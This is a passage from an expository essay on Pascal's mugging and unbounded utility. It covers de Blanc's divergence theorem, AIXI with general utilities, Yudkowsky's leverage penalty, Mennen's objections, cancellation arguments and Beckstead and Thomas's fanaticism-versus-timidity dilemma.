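The Busy Beaver numbers show how misleading the early terms of such a sum can be. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following rules for a fixed number of internal states. The Busy Beaver number for n states is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine with two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof that the number for five states is 47,176,870. For six states, the paper gives only a lower bound of 2^^^5, a tower of twos whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos.

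Suppose an agent thinks an act will save one life for every step some Turing machine takes before halting, or nobody if the machine never halts. Each life has utility 1. The agent doesn't know which machine it is. It gives a probability of 2^(−n) to the machine having n states and divides this equally among the (4(n + 1))^(2n) machines with n states.

| States | Number of machines | Most steps before halting | Contribution of the record machine |
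|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 20,736 | 6 | 0.00007 |
| 3 | 16,777,216 | 21 | 0.0000002 |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10^10 | 107 | 3 × 10^(−10) |
| 5 | 6.3 × 10^13 | 47,176,870 | 2 × 10^(−8) |
| 6 | 2.3 × 10^17 | more than 2^^^5 | more than 2^^^5 divided by 1.5 × 10^19 |

The first five record machines together contribute less than 0.01 of a life, so an agent that stopped there might reasonably think the sum was converging. But the sixth contributes practically 2^^^5 lives, since dividing such a large number by 1.5 × 10^19 makes no noticeable difference. The formula for the number of machines is computable, and the Busy Beaver numbers outgrow every computable sequence, so infinitely many record machines contribute more than 1.

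The agent couldn't even calculate these terms. In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) count 1,094 six-state machines that nobody has yet shown to either halt or run forever.

### Whole policies and more evidence

Under the 2007 theorem, the agent can avoid divergent sums only by repeating an input it has already tried, since the environment is a fixed function and will return the same result. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) removes this option by letting the agent and the environment take turns forever. Each observation can depend on all the agent's actions so far, so someone who has pressed a button a hundred times still can't be sure what the next press will do. Utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of observations, and the agent compares policies instead of single acts.

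For infinite sequences, the condition on utility is different. A utility function is "computably unbounded from above" if a program can sometimes use the observations so far to guarantee a minimum utility whatever follows, with no limit to how high that minimum can be. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. It is infinite if utility is bounded from below, because bad outcomes can subtract only a finite amount. If utility is computably unbounded from below, the expected utility of every policy is minus infinity or undefined. If it is computably unbounded in both directions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

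Learning more about the environment doesn't make the sums converge. Evidence rules out the hypotheses that conflict with it, and Bayes' rule then raises the probabilities of those that predicted it with certainty. If the observations so far had a prior probability of 2^(−1,000), each of those hypotheses becomes 2^1,000 times as probable as before. De Blanc's construction always includes infinitely many such hypotheses. For example, an environment might behave exactly like the ordinary world for a million steps and then provide 3^^^^3 units of utility. A million steps of ordinary experience support this hypothesis as much as the ordinary one. If the payoff doesn't come at the next step, the agent can reject the hypothesis, but similar ones with later payoffs remain.

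When every policy has an infinite or undefined expected utility, expected utility theory gives no reason to pay the mugger, refuse, or do anything else. Bostrom's Pascal, by contrast, had a finite expected gain from paying, which gave him a definite reason to hand over his wallet.

Comparing two acts hypothesis by hypothesis doesn't settle which is better either. Suppose the agent hasn't tried act a or act b and has a computable utility function with no upper limit. De Blanc's construction can produce hypotheses on which a yields enormous utility and b yields none, and others on which the reverse is true. The difference between the two expected utilities then has infinitely many terms above 1 and infinitely many below −1. A practical agent could get an answer by ignoring all programs over a certain length, but allowing slightly longer programs might reverse it.

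### Giving up an assumption

De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the result. He finds his own assumption that utility depends only on what the agent perceives especially doubtful. He compares it to supposing that a person cares about perceiving their family and friends, and not about them. His proof doesn't apply without this assumption, though he thinks it may be possible to extend the proof.

This offers little help to an agent that values other people's lives. The victims in Yudkowsky's mugging are outside our world, and the person the mugger threatens would never see them. A hypothesis in which an act saves 2^n unseen people takes no more bits to state than one in which the agent sees them, so the calculation with powers of two still applies.

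De Blanc also suggests considering fewer hypotheses. Excluding only the exotic ones, such as those based on Busy Beaver machines, wouldn't be enough under Solomonoff's weights, because hypotheses with a utility of 2^n already make the sum diverge. From n = 114 onwards, each one adds more than 1 to the sum, so the agent would have to give zero probability to all but finitely many of them. Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so if one of the excluded hypotheses were true, no evidence could convince the agent of it.

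A gentler approach keeps every hypothesis but lowers some probabilities so steeply that no computable function can stay below them. Yudkowsky considered penalizing hypotheses for the time and memory they take to compute. Suppose a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps has the weight 2^(−ℓ−t). In t steps it can write at most t binary digits, so its output is less than 2^t. If utility equals that number, the program contributes less than 2^(−ℓ), and the sum converges. If the utility of a number N is 4^N, the sum diverges again, so the penalty works for only some unbounded utility functions. Yudkowsky also doubted that explanations are less likely when they take more computing. If they were, we should suspect that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since that would take less computing. A leverage penalty instead depends on how much the agent's own act would affect.

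An uncomputable utility function can be unbounded and still give finite expected utilities, if it grows slowly enough. In the example with Turing machines, let the utility of saving some number of people be the smallest number of states with which a machine can run for at least that many steps before halting. An n-state machine then yields a utility of at most n, so the act's expected utility is at most 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …, which is 2. But this function gives 108 lives and 47,176,870 lives the same utility, 5. Someone who objects to a bound on the value of lives is unlikely to prefer this function.

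De Blanc's example of an uncomputable utility function is the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's observations. He states without proof that every policy then has a finite expected utility. This is true, at least for computable policies, under the sample prior in his paper, which gives program number i a weight proportional to 2^(−i). Program number i is about log₂ i bits long, so utility rises slowly enough for these weights to keep the sum finite.

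However, the claim fails under Solomonoff's weights. Consider observations that spell out a string of m bits and are all zeros after that. There are 2^m such sequences, and each has a program of about m + 2 log₂ m bits, plus a constant, so their combined probability is at least a constant divided by m². At least half of them have a complexity of m − 1 or more, because there are too few shorter programs to produce more than half. Their contribution to expected utility is therefore at least roughly a constant divided by m. Adding this up over every m gives a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which diverges, so whether expected utility converges depends on the prior even when the utility function is uncomputable.

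De Blanc thinks the simplest solution may be to bound the utility function, which guarantees that the sums converge, though a bound has drawbacks.

### Other goals for AIXI

Standard AIXI already has a bounded utility function, because its rewards come from a limited range and it discounts later rewards so that the total is always finite. The theorem therefore applies only to versions of AIXI with other goals. Cole Wyeth argues in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* that reward-seeking is not essential to the model, and he and Hutter have since developed a more general version.

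In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) allow any continuous utility function on histories of actions and observations. Continuity means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Under this condition, an optimal policy always exists.

The condition also rules out unbounded utility, because each action and observation comes from a finite set. If utility had no upper limit, at least one of the finitely many possible first steps would have to leave it unbounded. After that step, some second step would also have to leave it unbounded, and so on. Together these steps form an infinite history with some finite utility. But other histories that match it for arbitrarily many steps have far higher utilities, so the function isn't continuous. The generalization therefore allows AIXI many new goals but doesn't change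 de Blanc's result.

A bound on utility alone wouldn't guarantee an optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can press a button once, at any time t, for an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t. Its utility never exceeds 1, and every policy has a definite expected utility. But pressing one step later always earns more, and an agent that never presses gets nothing.

Wyeth and Hutter also reconsider programs that stop producing observations partway through. Earlier work treated the probability of this as the chance that the agent dies. They suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and they examine a cautious rule that assumes the worst continuation. If utility is unbounded and never negative, the sum is still infinite under this rule, because the environments in de Blanc's proof never stop producing observations and so contribute the same amounts as before.

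Wyeth describes *AIXI with general utility functions* as an early conference paper without complete proofs. He and Hutter plan to study utility functions that are harder to compute. If the agent keeps every computable hypothesis and its probabilities have a computable lower bound, an unbounded utility function of its observations can have finite expected utilities only if it is uncomputable.

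## Whether probabilities can shrink as fast as stakes grow

De Blanc's theorem doesn't rule out keeping an unbounded utility function and considering every computable hypothesis if some of the agent's probabilities fall so steeply that no positive computable function stays below them. Penalizing hypotheses only for the length of their descriptions doesn't make probabilities fall this steeply. The probabilities would have to depend on the stakes themselves, and the agent would need some reason to believe that they do.

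### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested such a reason in reply to Yudkowsky's original post. Very few people can ever be in a position to decide what happens to a vast number of others, so anyone who seems to be in that position should start out doubting it.

Yudkowsky works this out in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). He counts a person as "solely responsible" for an event if the chain of causes runs through no more than ten people's decisions, so at most ten people can be solely responsible for any one event. He also supposes that at most ten events can largely settle how a person's life goes. So at most 10 × 10 = 100 people can decide any one person's fate. In a world of M people, there are then at most 100M pairs of a decider and a person whose fate they decide. Someone who decides the fate of N people accounts for N of these pairs, so at most 100M/N people can do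 so. The chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is at most 100/N.

A leverage penalty caps the agent's prior probability of deciding the fates of N people at 100/N. Multiplying that probability by N gives at most 100, however large N is, so the stranger in the alley gains nothing by raising his offer from a million lives to 3^^^^3.

The penalty doesn't make expected utility converge if the agent applies it to each promise separately. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/N to saving N lives, 1/(N + 1) to saving N + 1 lives, and so on. Each possibility adds one expected life, so the sum diverges. The agent would also find the mugger's offer attractive, since five dollars is cheap for one expected life. Yudkowsky imagines it haggling by offering a penny for a five-hundredth as many lives. That outcome is 500 times as probable, so the agent again expects to save one life.

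He therefore combines the leverage penalty with a simplicity prior. If a hypothesis takes ℓ bits to describe and gives the agent power over N lives, its probability is about 2^(−ℓ)/N, so it contributes about 2^(−ℓ) lives to the expected utility. These contributions add up to at most one life. If the mugger's story takes 40 bits, his offer is worth about a trillionth of a life. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to the combined prior because calculating the penalty requires running a program to find N, and no general method can tell which programs will finish.

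Hanson's count of people doesn't cover Bostrom's mugger, who promises Pascal extra days of his own life. Yudkowsky's more general version counts points in a network of causes and effects. In a life of 10^18 days, only a few days can determine what happens on all the others, so Pascal should start with a probability of roughly 10^(−18) that today is one of them. This works only if value comes in units that the agent can count. If there were no limit to how good a single moment could be, the penalty would not apply to a promise of one extremely good moment. The count also assumes a finite world, because "at most 100M/N people" sets no limit when M is infinite. Yudkowsky replies that if the trouble appears only when infinity is involved, the problem may be with infinity.

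### Evidence that can never be enough

Yudkowsky uses the name "Pascal's Muggle" for an agent that cannot recognize a vast opportunity even when it is real. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives, or 10^(10^100), if the agent gives him five dollars. The agent refuses because it puts the chance of having that much influence at about one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky and reveals himself seated at a console in a higher universe. The agent now accepts that he has strange powers, but still refuses to believe that paying him will save a googolplex people.

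The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly. The rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. One bit of evidence doubles the odds. A hypothesis with probability 2^(−100) needs 100 bits to reach even odds, as many as a person gets from watching 100 coin tosses. A hypothesis with a probability of one in a googolplex needs about 3.3 × 10^100 bits.

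Yudkowsky estimates that the evidence a human brain could take in over a century has a likelihood ratio of at most 10^(10^26). This bound is generous, because his assumptions of a million bits of sensory data per second, each with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error, give only about 10^(4 × 10^16). Even the larger ratio would leave a probability of one in a googolplex practically unchanged, since it subtracts only 10^26 from an exponent of 10^100.

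The same prior would interfere with science. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people. If they are right, people alive today have influence over a googolplex of lives, because they could prevent those lives by destroying civilization. Her colleague tells her that, by this prior, the equations must be wrong, however well they fit.

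The difficulty does not arise for stakes the size of the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that the outcome depends on the 100 billion humans who have ever lived. The penalty gives a prior of about 10^(−68) for being one of those humans. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and a person gets far more than this by looking around a room, provided that few other beings have the same experience.

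He also noticed that the agent's behaviour may be more sensible than its beliefs. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more probable if the mugger is honest than if he is lying, and the prior probability of his claim is 1/N.

| Lives promised, N | Bits needed for even odds | Probability after the evidence | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 20 | 0.999 | 999,000 |
| 10^18 | 60 | 10^(−9) | 10^9 |
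| 10^80 | 266 | 10^(−71) | 10^9 |
| 10^(10^100) | 3.3 × 10^100 | about 10^(−10^100) | 10^9 |

For all but the smallest promise, paying saves a billion lives in expectation, so the agent pays. Its response now depends on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the promise. Yet it pays even though it is almost certain that this will do no good. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning a bit suspicious, although he prefers it to ignoring the evidence.

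If Yudkowsky saw the sky tear open, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong. A well-calibrated person should almost never see strong evidence for something they had considered astronomically improbable, so when they do, they should question how they arrived at the probability. The mugger replies that if Yudkowsky would believe him after seeing the sky open, Bayes' rule implies that Yudkowsky already gives the claim a probability of at least 10^(−10^26), which is more than enough to make paying worthwhile. Yudkowsky admits that he is inconsistent here. He argues that a reasoner with limited computing power can discover that its prior was mistaken, but only when the evidence arrives, not when somebody asks it to imagine the evidence.

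Daniel Kokotajlo gives a numerical version of the mugger's argument. Suppose the mugger takes you through a portal for several days of adventures in other dimensions, and afterwards you think it more likely that he is honest than that you are a Boltzmann brain, a brain that formed by a chance fluctuation of matter and is imagining everything. Kokotajlo puts the probability of such a fluctuation at about 1/e^(10^66), and the probability that it would produce exactly those experiences at about 1/2^(10^12). To believe the mugger afterwards, you must have initially given his story a probability greater than the product of these, which is roughly 10^(−4 × 10^65). A googolplex multiplied by even that probability is still practically a googolplex.

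A defender of the penalty can reject the first step. On Hanson's reasoning, nearly everyone who seems able to help 3^^^3 people is hallucinating, so you should keep believing that you are a Boltzmann brain however long the adventures last. This position is consistent, but it means that no experience could ever convince you that the stakes were real.

### Mennen's objection

Yudkowsky argues that anyone who refuses the mugger must give his claim a probability of about 1/3^^^3 or less. Alex Mennen points out that this follows only if saving 3^^^3 lives has about 3^^^3 times the utility of saving one, an assumption he calls the linear utility hypothesis. If utility levels off instead, a person can refuse without giving the mugger's claim such a small probability.

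In *Against the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Penalty* (2017), Mennen sets aside whether the sums converge and argues that unbounded utility leads to insane behaviour in concrete situations. His example is a choice between a future civilization of 10^100 people living long and happy lives, and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of 10^102 such people and a 90 percent chance that humanity goes extinct immediately. He thinks almost everybody would choose the first, but linear utility makes the second ten times as good. A leverage penalty doesn't help, because the example contains no tiny probability for it to reduce. An agent that began with a prior of 10^(−100) for having such a choice could overcome it with about 330 bits of evidence.

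Mennen also attacks the penalty directly, with an argument he takes up again in *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*. He supposes that 3^^^3 copies of you are dealing with Matrix Lords, Yudkowsky's name for beings who run our world as a simulation, and that each copy can save one life by paying. None of the copies has unusual influence, so the penalty doesn't apply. But they all reason alike, so if one pays, they all do. If you evaluate your choice by what all the copies will do, 3^^^3 lives depend on it.

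Readers replied that the copies might instead be meeting impostors, at whatever rate people normally pretend to be Matrix Lords. This is far more probable, and paying would then waste five dollars 3^^^3 times. The number of copies cancels because it appears on both sides of the comparison, so if impostors are a trillion times as probable as real Matrix Lords, you should pay only if a life is worth more than five trillion dollars.

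The reply deals with this mugger, but it doesn't make the sums converge. Hypotheses with vastly more copies of the agent need only slightly longer descriptions, so the total at stake again grows faster than the probability shrinks. An agent can avoid this by counting only what its own act causes and ignoring what its copies do. Whether the leverage penalty works therefore depends on whether an agent should evaluate choices that way, which is disputed.

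### Whether beliefs may depend on what is at stake

Several readers of *Pascal's Muggle* objected to changing probabilities at all. A utility function is meant to express what an agent wants, so if it leads to unacceptable choices, it may do so incorrectly. But probabilities are supposed to describe the world, and an agent that lowers them because its expected utility sum would otherwise diverge is changing its beliefs for a reason unrelated to their truth.

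Yudkowsky asks what kind of world would make the combined prior accurate. His best answer is a multiverse containing every world that a program could generate. Simpler worlds have more of what he calls "magical reality fluid", a deliberately silly name because he says he doesn't understand the concept. Each world divides its share equally among its parts, so each part of a world with 3^^^3 parts gets 1/3^^^3 of that world's share. The only independent evidence he offers is a resemblance to how quantum mechanics assigns probabilities.

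Hanson's argument rests on a fact about the world, that few people can decide the fate of many, but it justifies a penalty no steeper than about 1/N. If an agent's utility is the square of the number of lives saved, a 100/N probability of saving N lives still gives an expected utility of 100N, which grows without limit. This agent would need a penalty of at least 1/N² to keep its expected utility bounded. But it lives in the same world as an agent with linear utility and has the same evidence about its own position. If each adopted the penalty needed to bound its own expected utility, they would assign different probabilities to the same event only because they wanted different things.

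One reader asked about bystanders, whom the mugger isn't asking for money. The penalty therefore seems to let them believe him while the person he is talking to cannot. The counting argument can extend to bystanders. If at most ten people witness each such decision, the chance of being a witness is at most 1,000/N, so bystanders should be nearly as doubtful.

### Whether larger promises are less believable

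A simpler reply is that the mugger becomes less credible as his promise grows. Bostrom's Pascal says this at first, and it is surely true of ordinary promises. But this protects the agent only if credibility falls at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the size of the promise. One participant in the discussion of *Pascal's Mugging* considers someone who gives a stranger's threat to kill 3^^^3 people only a 1 in √(3^^^3) chance of being true. Even with such extreme doubt, the expected number of deaths is √(3^^^3). Under the same rule, a promise of 10^18 lives would have an expected gain of a billion lives.

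Suspicion of liars can't by itself make a promise's credibility fall as fast as the number of lives promised grows. Let h(N) be the probability that someone who really had such powers would promise exactly N lives, and l(N) the probability that a liar would. The odds that the promise is genuine are the prior odds that the speaker has the powers, multiplied by h(N)/l(N). Because l(N) cannot exceed 1, however attractive N is to liars, these odds can fall in proportion to 1/N only if h(N) falls at least that fast.

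The probabilities of all possible promises add up to at most 1, but this does not force h(N) to fall that fast for every N. The probabilities cannot all be 1/N or more for large N, because their sum would diverge, but some of them can be much higher than 1/N. Suppose an honest mugger promises a tower of k threes with probability 2^(−k). These probabilities add up to 1. A tower of four threes is then half as probable as a tower of three, although it is vastly larger.

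A simplicity prior penalizes a scenario for the length of its description, and a huge number can have a short description. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky allows that a full description of the mugger's world might take more than 332 bits, which would put its probability below 10^(−100) and offset a promise of 10^100 lives. Offsetting a promise of a googolplex lives would require a description of about 3.3 × 10^100 bits, far more than the scenario needs. He therefore thinks that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the problem. He would give a random person less than a 1 in 10^18 chance of being a Matrix Lord, so an offer of 10^18 happy days is worth less to him than the single day that Pascal's wallet is worth.

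Another participant in the 2007 discussion argued that once a number is too large to check or even imagine, the victim learns nothing from it, because a mugger might as well exaggerate. But then a larger number should not make him more suspicious. The promise's credibility stops falling while its size keeps growing, which is why Pascal hands over his wallet in Bostrom's story.

The agent might also doubt its own calculation. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. In it, Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow for mistakes about his true expected utilities, and the two discuss how far this would help him plan against future muggings. If the chance of a mistake is the same for every promise, the mugger can make up for it by promising more. Doubt protects Pascal only if the chance that his calculation is right falls as fast as the calculated gain rises.

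### Cancelling out

The remaining reply is that for every hypothesis on which paying saves 3^^^3 people, there is another on which paying kills them, so the two cancel. Readers of Yudkowsky's first post already tried this reply.

Even if the two hypotheses start out equally probable, their expected effects no longer cancel if the mugger's words are slightly more likely under one of them. Suppose that paying has a 10^(−30) probability of saving 10^100 people and the same probability of killing them, and that the mugger's words make saving more probable by one part in a million. The difference in probability is 10^(−36), so paying saves 10^64 lives in expectation. Yudkowsky points out that only a mathematical requirement that the two probabilities remain equal could prevent this. Evidence about the mugger's honesty makes them unequal.

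*Alternate Approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, an online discussion, notes that a shift of one in a googolplex decides the choice only if the probabilities were already balanced to within one in a googolplex. If they were not, some other difference decided the agent's choices before the mugger spoke. The mugger may then fail to change what the agent does, but the agent is no better off, because an improbable outcome was already determining its choices.

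Kokotajlo makes a similar comparison with a malaria charity. A child saved by a donation might grow up to discover other dimensions and rescue 10^(10^(10^10)) people there. It isn't obvious that this is less probable than the mugger's story, so an agent that maximizes expected utility may have no reason to prefer the mugger to the charity. But suppose the mugger's story has a probability of 1/M and the charity's has 1/(M + 1), where M is 10^(10^10). The difference is about 1/M², or 10^(−2 × 10^10). Multiplying the number of lives by this difference still leaves practically the same number, so the agent should give everything to the mugger.

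He contrasts this with ordinary uncertainty about the distant future. Helping an old woman across the street might cause a hurricane decades later, and so might leaving her on the kerb. If the two probabilities differ by one part in a trillion trillion, the difference hardly matters, because a hurricane does limited damage. Approximate cancellation is enough when the stakes have a limit, but without one, cancellation has to be exact for every one of infinitely many pairs.

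Even exact cancellation doesn't give a definite answer when the sum diverges. Suppose an act has outcomes that contribute 1, −1, 2, −2, 4, −4 and so on to its expected utility. Matching each good outcome with the equally large bad one gives 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0. Leaving the first 1 alone and matching each bad outcome with the next good one gives 1 + (−1 + 2) + (−2 + 4) + …, or 1 + 1 + 2 + …, which grows without limit. Leaving the first −1 alone and matching each good outcome with the next bad one gives −1 + (1 − 2) + (2 − 4) + …, which falls without limit. The outcomes and probabilities are the same in all three sums, so the agent needs a reason to prefer the first matching before concluding that the act is worth 0.

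Kokotajlo illustrates the problem by charting each act's possible outcomes as stars. A star is farther to the right the less probable the outcome is, and farther above or below a middle line the better or worse it is. Stars that are farther to the right than they are from the line contribute little to the act's expected utility. For a donation to the malaria charity, the leftmost stars are familiar outcomes close to the line, such as saving a child. Toward the right, the stars spread ever farther above and below the line, and they include outcomes in which visitors from other dimensions rescue or kill vast numbers of people. He calls this a "funnel-shaped action profile". As in the series of alternating gains and losses, the agent's estimate swings more widely as it considers more of the chart, and the last stars it counts before stopping largely determine its choice.

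A reader objected that most bizarre possibilities are neither very good nor very bad, so considering more of them need not change the estimate of expected utility much. Kokotajlo agreed that most new outcomes make little difference. But he said the estimate never settles, because every so often another outcome makes all the earlier ones negligible by comparison, however many have already been considered.

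Cancellation would not necessarily restore common sense either. Kokotajlo considers hypotheses in which a genie loves a particular act and rewards it with utility X. These hypotheses are short, and X can be as large as any program that fits in the remaining length can output. Unless some more probable family of hypotheses has equally large stakes, an act that genies are slightly more likely to love will rank higher, regardless of how much good it does otherwise.

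### What a successful reply would have to prove

To argue that small probabilities protect an agent with unbounded utility, one would have to show that, for every act, the sum of each outcome's probability times the size of its utility is finite. For that to hold, the chance that an act's stakes are at least N units of utility must fall faster than 1/N as N grows.

If the agent's prior did meet this condition, ordinary learning could not undo it. Bayes' rule never multiplies a hypothesis's probability by more than 1/P(E), where P(E) is the probability the agent gave the evidence beforehand. Evidence with a prior probability of one in a billion can therefore make the total at most a billion times as large. According to Mennen, defenders of unbounded utility often use this argument to claim that an agent needn't rank the gambles that make its sums diverge. For example, if outcome n starts with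 a probability proportional to 1/3^n, no finite amount of evidence can raise it to 1/2^n for every n. The argument is relevant to the dispute over infinite mixtures of gambles, but it assumes a suitable prior and gives no reason to adopt one.

There must also be a reason to think the condition holds, other than the agent's need for it. Hanson's argument comes closest to giving one, but it applies only if utility rises no faster than the number of people or moments affected, the world is finite, and the agent doesn't count its copies' choices as its own. Even a finite total could be large enough to outweigh every ordinary good, so the argument would also have to show that distant possibilities make little difference between the acts the agent is considering.

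Even a complete proof that probabilities shrink as fast as stakes grow would change only what the agent believes about its situation. Its preferences would remain fanatical, and it would act on them if it ever became convinced that it had the choice.

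## How small reasonable trades lead to extreme gambles

The agents considered so far had fanatical preferences because they multiplied probabilities by utilities with no upper limit. A person who has never assigned utilities can reach the same preferences by accepting a series of trades that each look very favorable.

### Devil at Your Deathbed

In Beckstead and Thomas's example, Devil at Your Deathbed, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Every further trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

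After ten trades, you hold a ticket for 10 billion years that has a 99 percent chance of working. After 693 trades, the chance is just below one half. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is about 2 × 10^(−22), and you die shortly afterwards.

It is hard to say where you should have stopped. If you keep the ticket for 10 billion years, you turn down ten times as much life because the probability would fall from 0.990 to 0.989, even though you have already accepted the same terms ten times.

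Eliezer Yudkowsky described a similar chain, the lifespan dilemma, before Beckstead's version appeared in his 2013 dissertation. Yudkowsky based it on an argument by Wei Dai. *Lifespan Dilemma*, a wiki entry by steven0461 and Yudkowsky begun in 2012, compares two options. The first will probably give the agent 10^(10^10) years of life. The second brings almost certain death, with a chance of perhaps 1 in 10^1,000 of living unimaginably longer. Most people would want the first option. But if the second lifespan is long enough, a chain of small steps leads from the first option to the second, and each step looks like an improvement. If each step reduces the remaining chance by a thousandth, the chain needs about 2.3 million steps.

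According to the entry, an agent can refuse either by adopting a bounded utility function or by not maximizing expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that the second option isn't enough by itself, because their argument doesn't assume that the agent maximizes expected utility.

### The three-way choice

The argument needs two premises. The first is that some fixed percentage loss of probability, however small, is always worth accepting for a large enough finite increase in the payoff. Rejecting this premise is called timidity. The second is transitivity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

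Let s be the acceptable fraction and x a guaranteed payoff. By the first premise, some larger payoff with probability 1 − s is better than a guaranteed x. Some still larger payoff with probability (1 − s)² is better than that, and so on. After n steps, transitivity implies that a (1 − s)ⁿ chance of some finite payoff y is better than a guaranteed x.

For any positive probability p, enough steps bring (1 − s)^n below p, since 1 − s is less than 1. A p chance of y is at least as good as a smaller chance of y, so it is also better than getting x for certain. Because this holds for any x and p, it is fanaticism. If s is a thousandth, it takes about 48,000 steps to reach a probability of 10^(−21), and if s is a millionth, it takes about 48 million. Anyone who compares such gambles must therefore accept fanaticism, accept timidity or give up transitivity.

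The acceptable fraction must stay the same along the chain. If you gave up 0.1 percent of your chance in the first trade, half that percentage in the second, and so on, your chance would never fall below 0.998. An agent with bounded utility behaves roughly like this. Suppose its utility for x years is 1 − e^(−x/1,000). It accepts the devil's first four trades, which bring it to 10,000 years and a utility of 0.99995. It then refuses the trade for 100,000 years, and it would give up no more than 0.0045 percent of its remaining chance for a longer life, however long.

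Slowly growing utility doesn't guarantee that the trades stop. An agent with utility log(1 + x) accepts 999 trades and refuses the next one, but the devil can persuade it to continue by offering more than ten times as many years. If he squares the number of years at each trade after the first, the utility roughly doubles every time, and the agent will keep accepting, however small the probability becomes.

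An agent that maximizes expected utility is therefore still fanatical exactly when its utility has no upper limit, since only then is there a large enough prize for every positive probability. Timidity requires an upper limit on utility.

The same choice arises for bad outcomes. Ten years of misery with probability 0.999 seems worse than one year for certain, and a hundred years with probability 0.998 seems worse still. Repeating such steps leads to the conclusion that a negligible chance of an immensely long misery is worse than the certain year.

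### Why caution about risk doesn't help

Too little caution might explain why someone makes all 50,000 trades. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, treats caution separately from how good the outcomes are. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. The function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p², which gives a 1/2 chance of an improvement a weight of only 1/4.

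A ticket that gives x with probability p and otherwise nothing is then worth r(p) × u(x). With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance has a weight of 10^(−12), so the ticket is better than the sure payoff only if the prize has more than 10^12 times the payoff's utility. But such a prize exists if utility has no upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas point out that r(p) is still positive, so the theory leads to fanaticism just as ordinary expected utility theory does.

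Even an absurdly cautious agent may accept every one of the devil's trades. Suppose utility is the number of happy years and the agent weights a probability p by r(p) = p^1,000. This agent values a 99 percent chance of a prize at about 1/23,000 of the prize. Yet each trade multiplies the weight by about 0.37 and the years by 10, so the agent accepts them all.

An upper limit on utility would stop small trades from leading to extreme gambles. But because Buchak's theory already uses r to represent caution, the limit would have to mean that further years add almost nothing of value. Wilkinson notes that the agent could also avoid the gambles if r gave some positive probabilities a weight of zero, which amounts to ignoring small probabilities and has its own problems.

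### Refusing a trade or giving up transitivity

Wilkinson defends fanaticism, but he doesn't think the chain of trades is enough to establish it. A critic can say that at some point, perhaps a vague or unknown one, no increase in the payoff makes up for a further loss of probability. This view is a little counterintuitive, but it may be easier to believe than fanaticism.

When the payoff is years of your own life, the critic can also say that you would eventually get bored and that further years would be worthless. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical of this, and the objection doesn't apply when the payoff is the number of people saved, since saving more people doesn't make any of them bored. They also note that most chain arguments trade the length of a life against its quality, where somebody might claim to find a natural break, whereas there is no natural boundary between high and low probabilities.

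The philosopher Larry Temkin defends giving up transitivity in *Rethinking the Good* (2012). He argues that different considerations can matter when comparing different pairs of options. Neighbouring tickets have almost the same chance of working, so the tenfold gain seems decisive when you compare them. When you compare the first ticket with the last, it matters most that the last will almost certainly leave you with nothing. If the two comparisons depend on different considerations, there is no reason to expect their results to fit into a single ranking.

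Wilkinson replies that the best arguments of this kind assume several distinct kinds of value, whereas his argument concerns only one. A defender of Temkin could answer that probability and payoff size differ enough to serve the same purpose in the argument as distinct kinds of value.

Giving up transitivity doesn't stop the trades. If you think each new ticket is better than the one you hold, and act on that, you still end up with the last one. If you also prefer the first ticket to the last, you would give up an hour of your year to get the first one back, and the devil could then start again. You could avoid this cycle by saying that neither the first ticket nor the last is better, which still violates transitivity. But Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the intuitions against fanaticism, taken in full generality, conflict even with a ban on cycles, when it is combined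 with a minimal dominance principle and the assumption that any outcome can be made better or worse.

Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity. But they accept that their paper is a fair reason to consider doing so more seriously, because it raises new problems for fanaticism and timidity and none for giving up transitivity.

### Multiplying the stakes

Wilkinson's next argument uses a principle he calls scale independence. He thinks that multiplying all the payoffs in a choice by the same number should not change how the options rank. Suppose that, contrary to fanaticism, a one-in-a-billion chance of a finite benefit is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain, however large the benefit. There are then two possibilities.

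One possibility is that a one-in-a-billion chance of some benefit is better than a smaller benefit that is certain, such as saving one life. But if both payoffs are multiplied by 1,000, so that the certain option saves 1,000 lives, the gamble is no longer better. This violates scale independence, because the probabilities and the ratio between the payoffs haven't changed.

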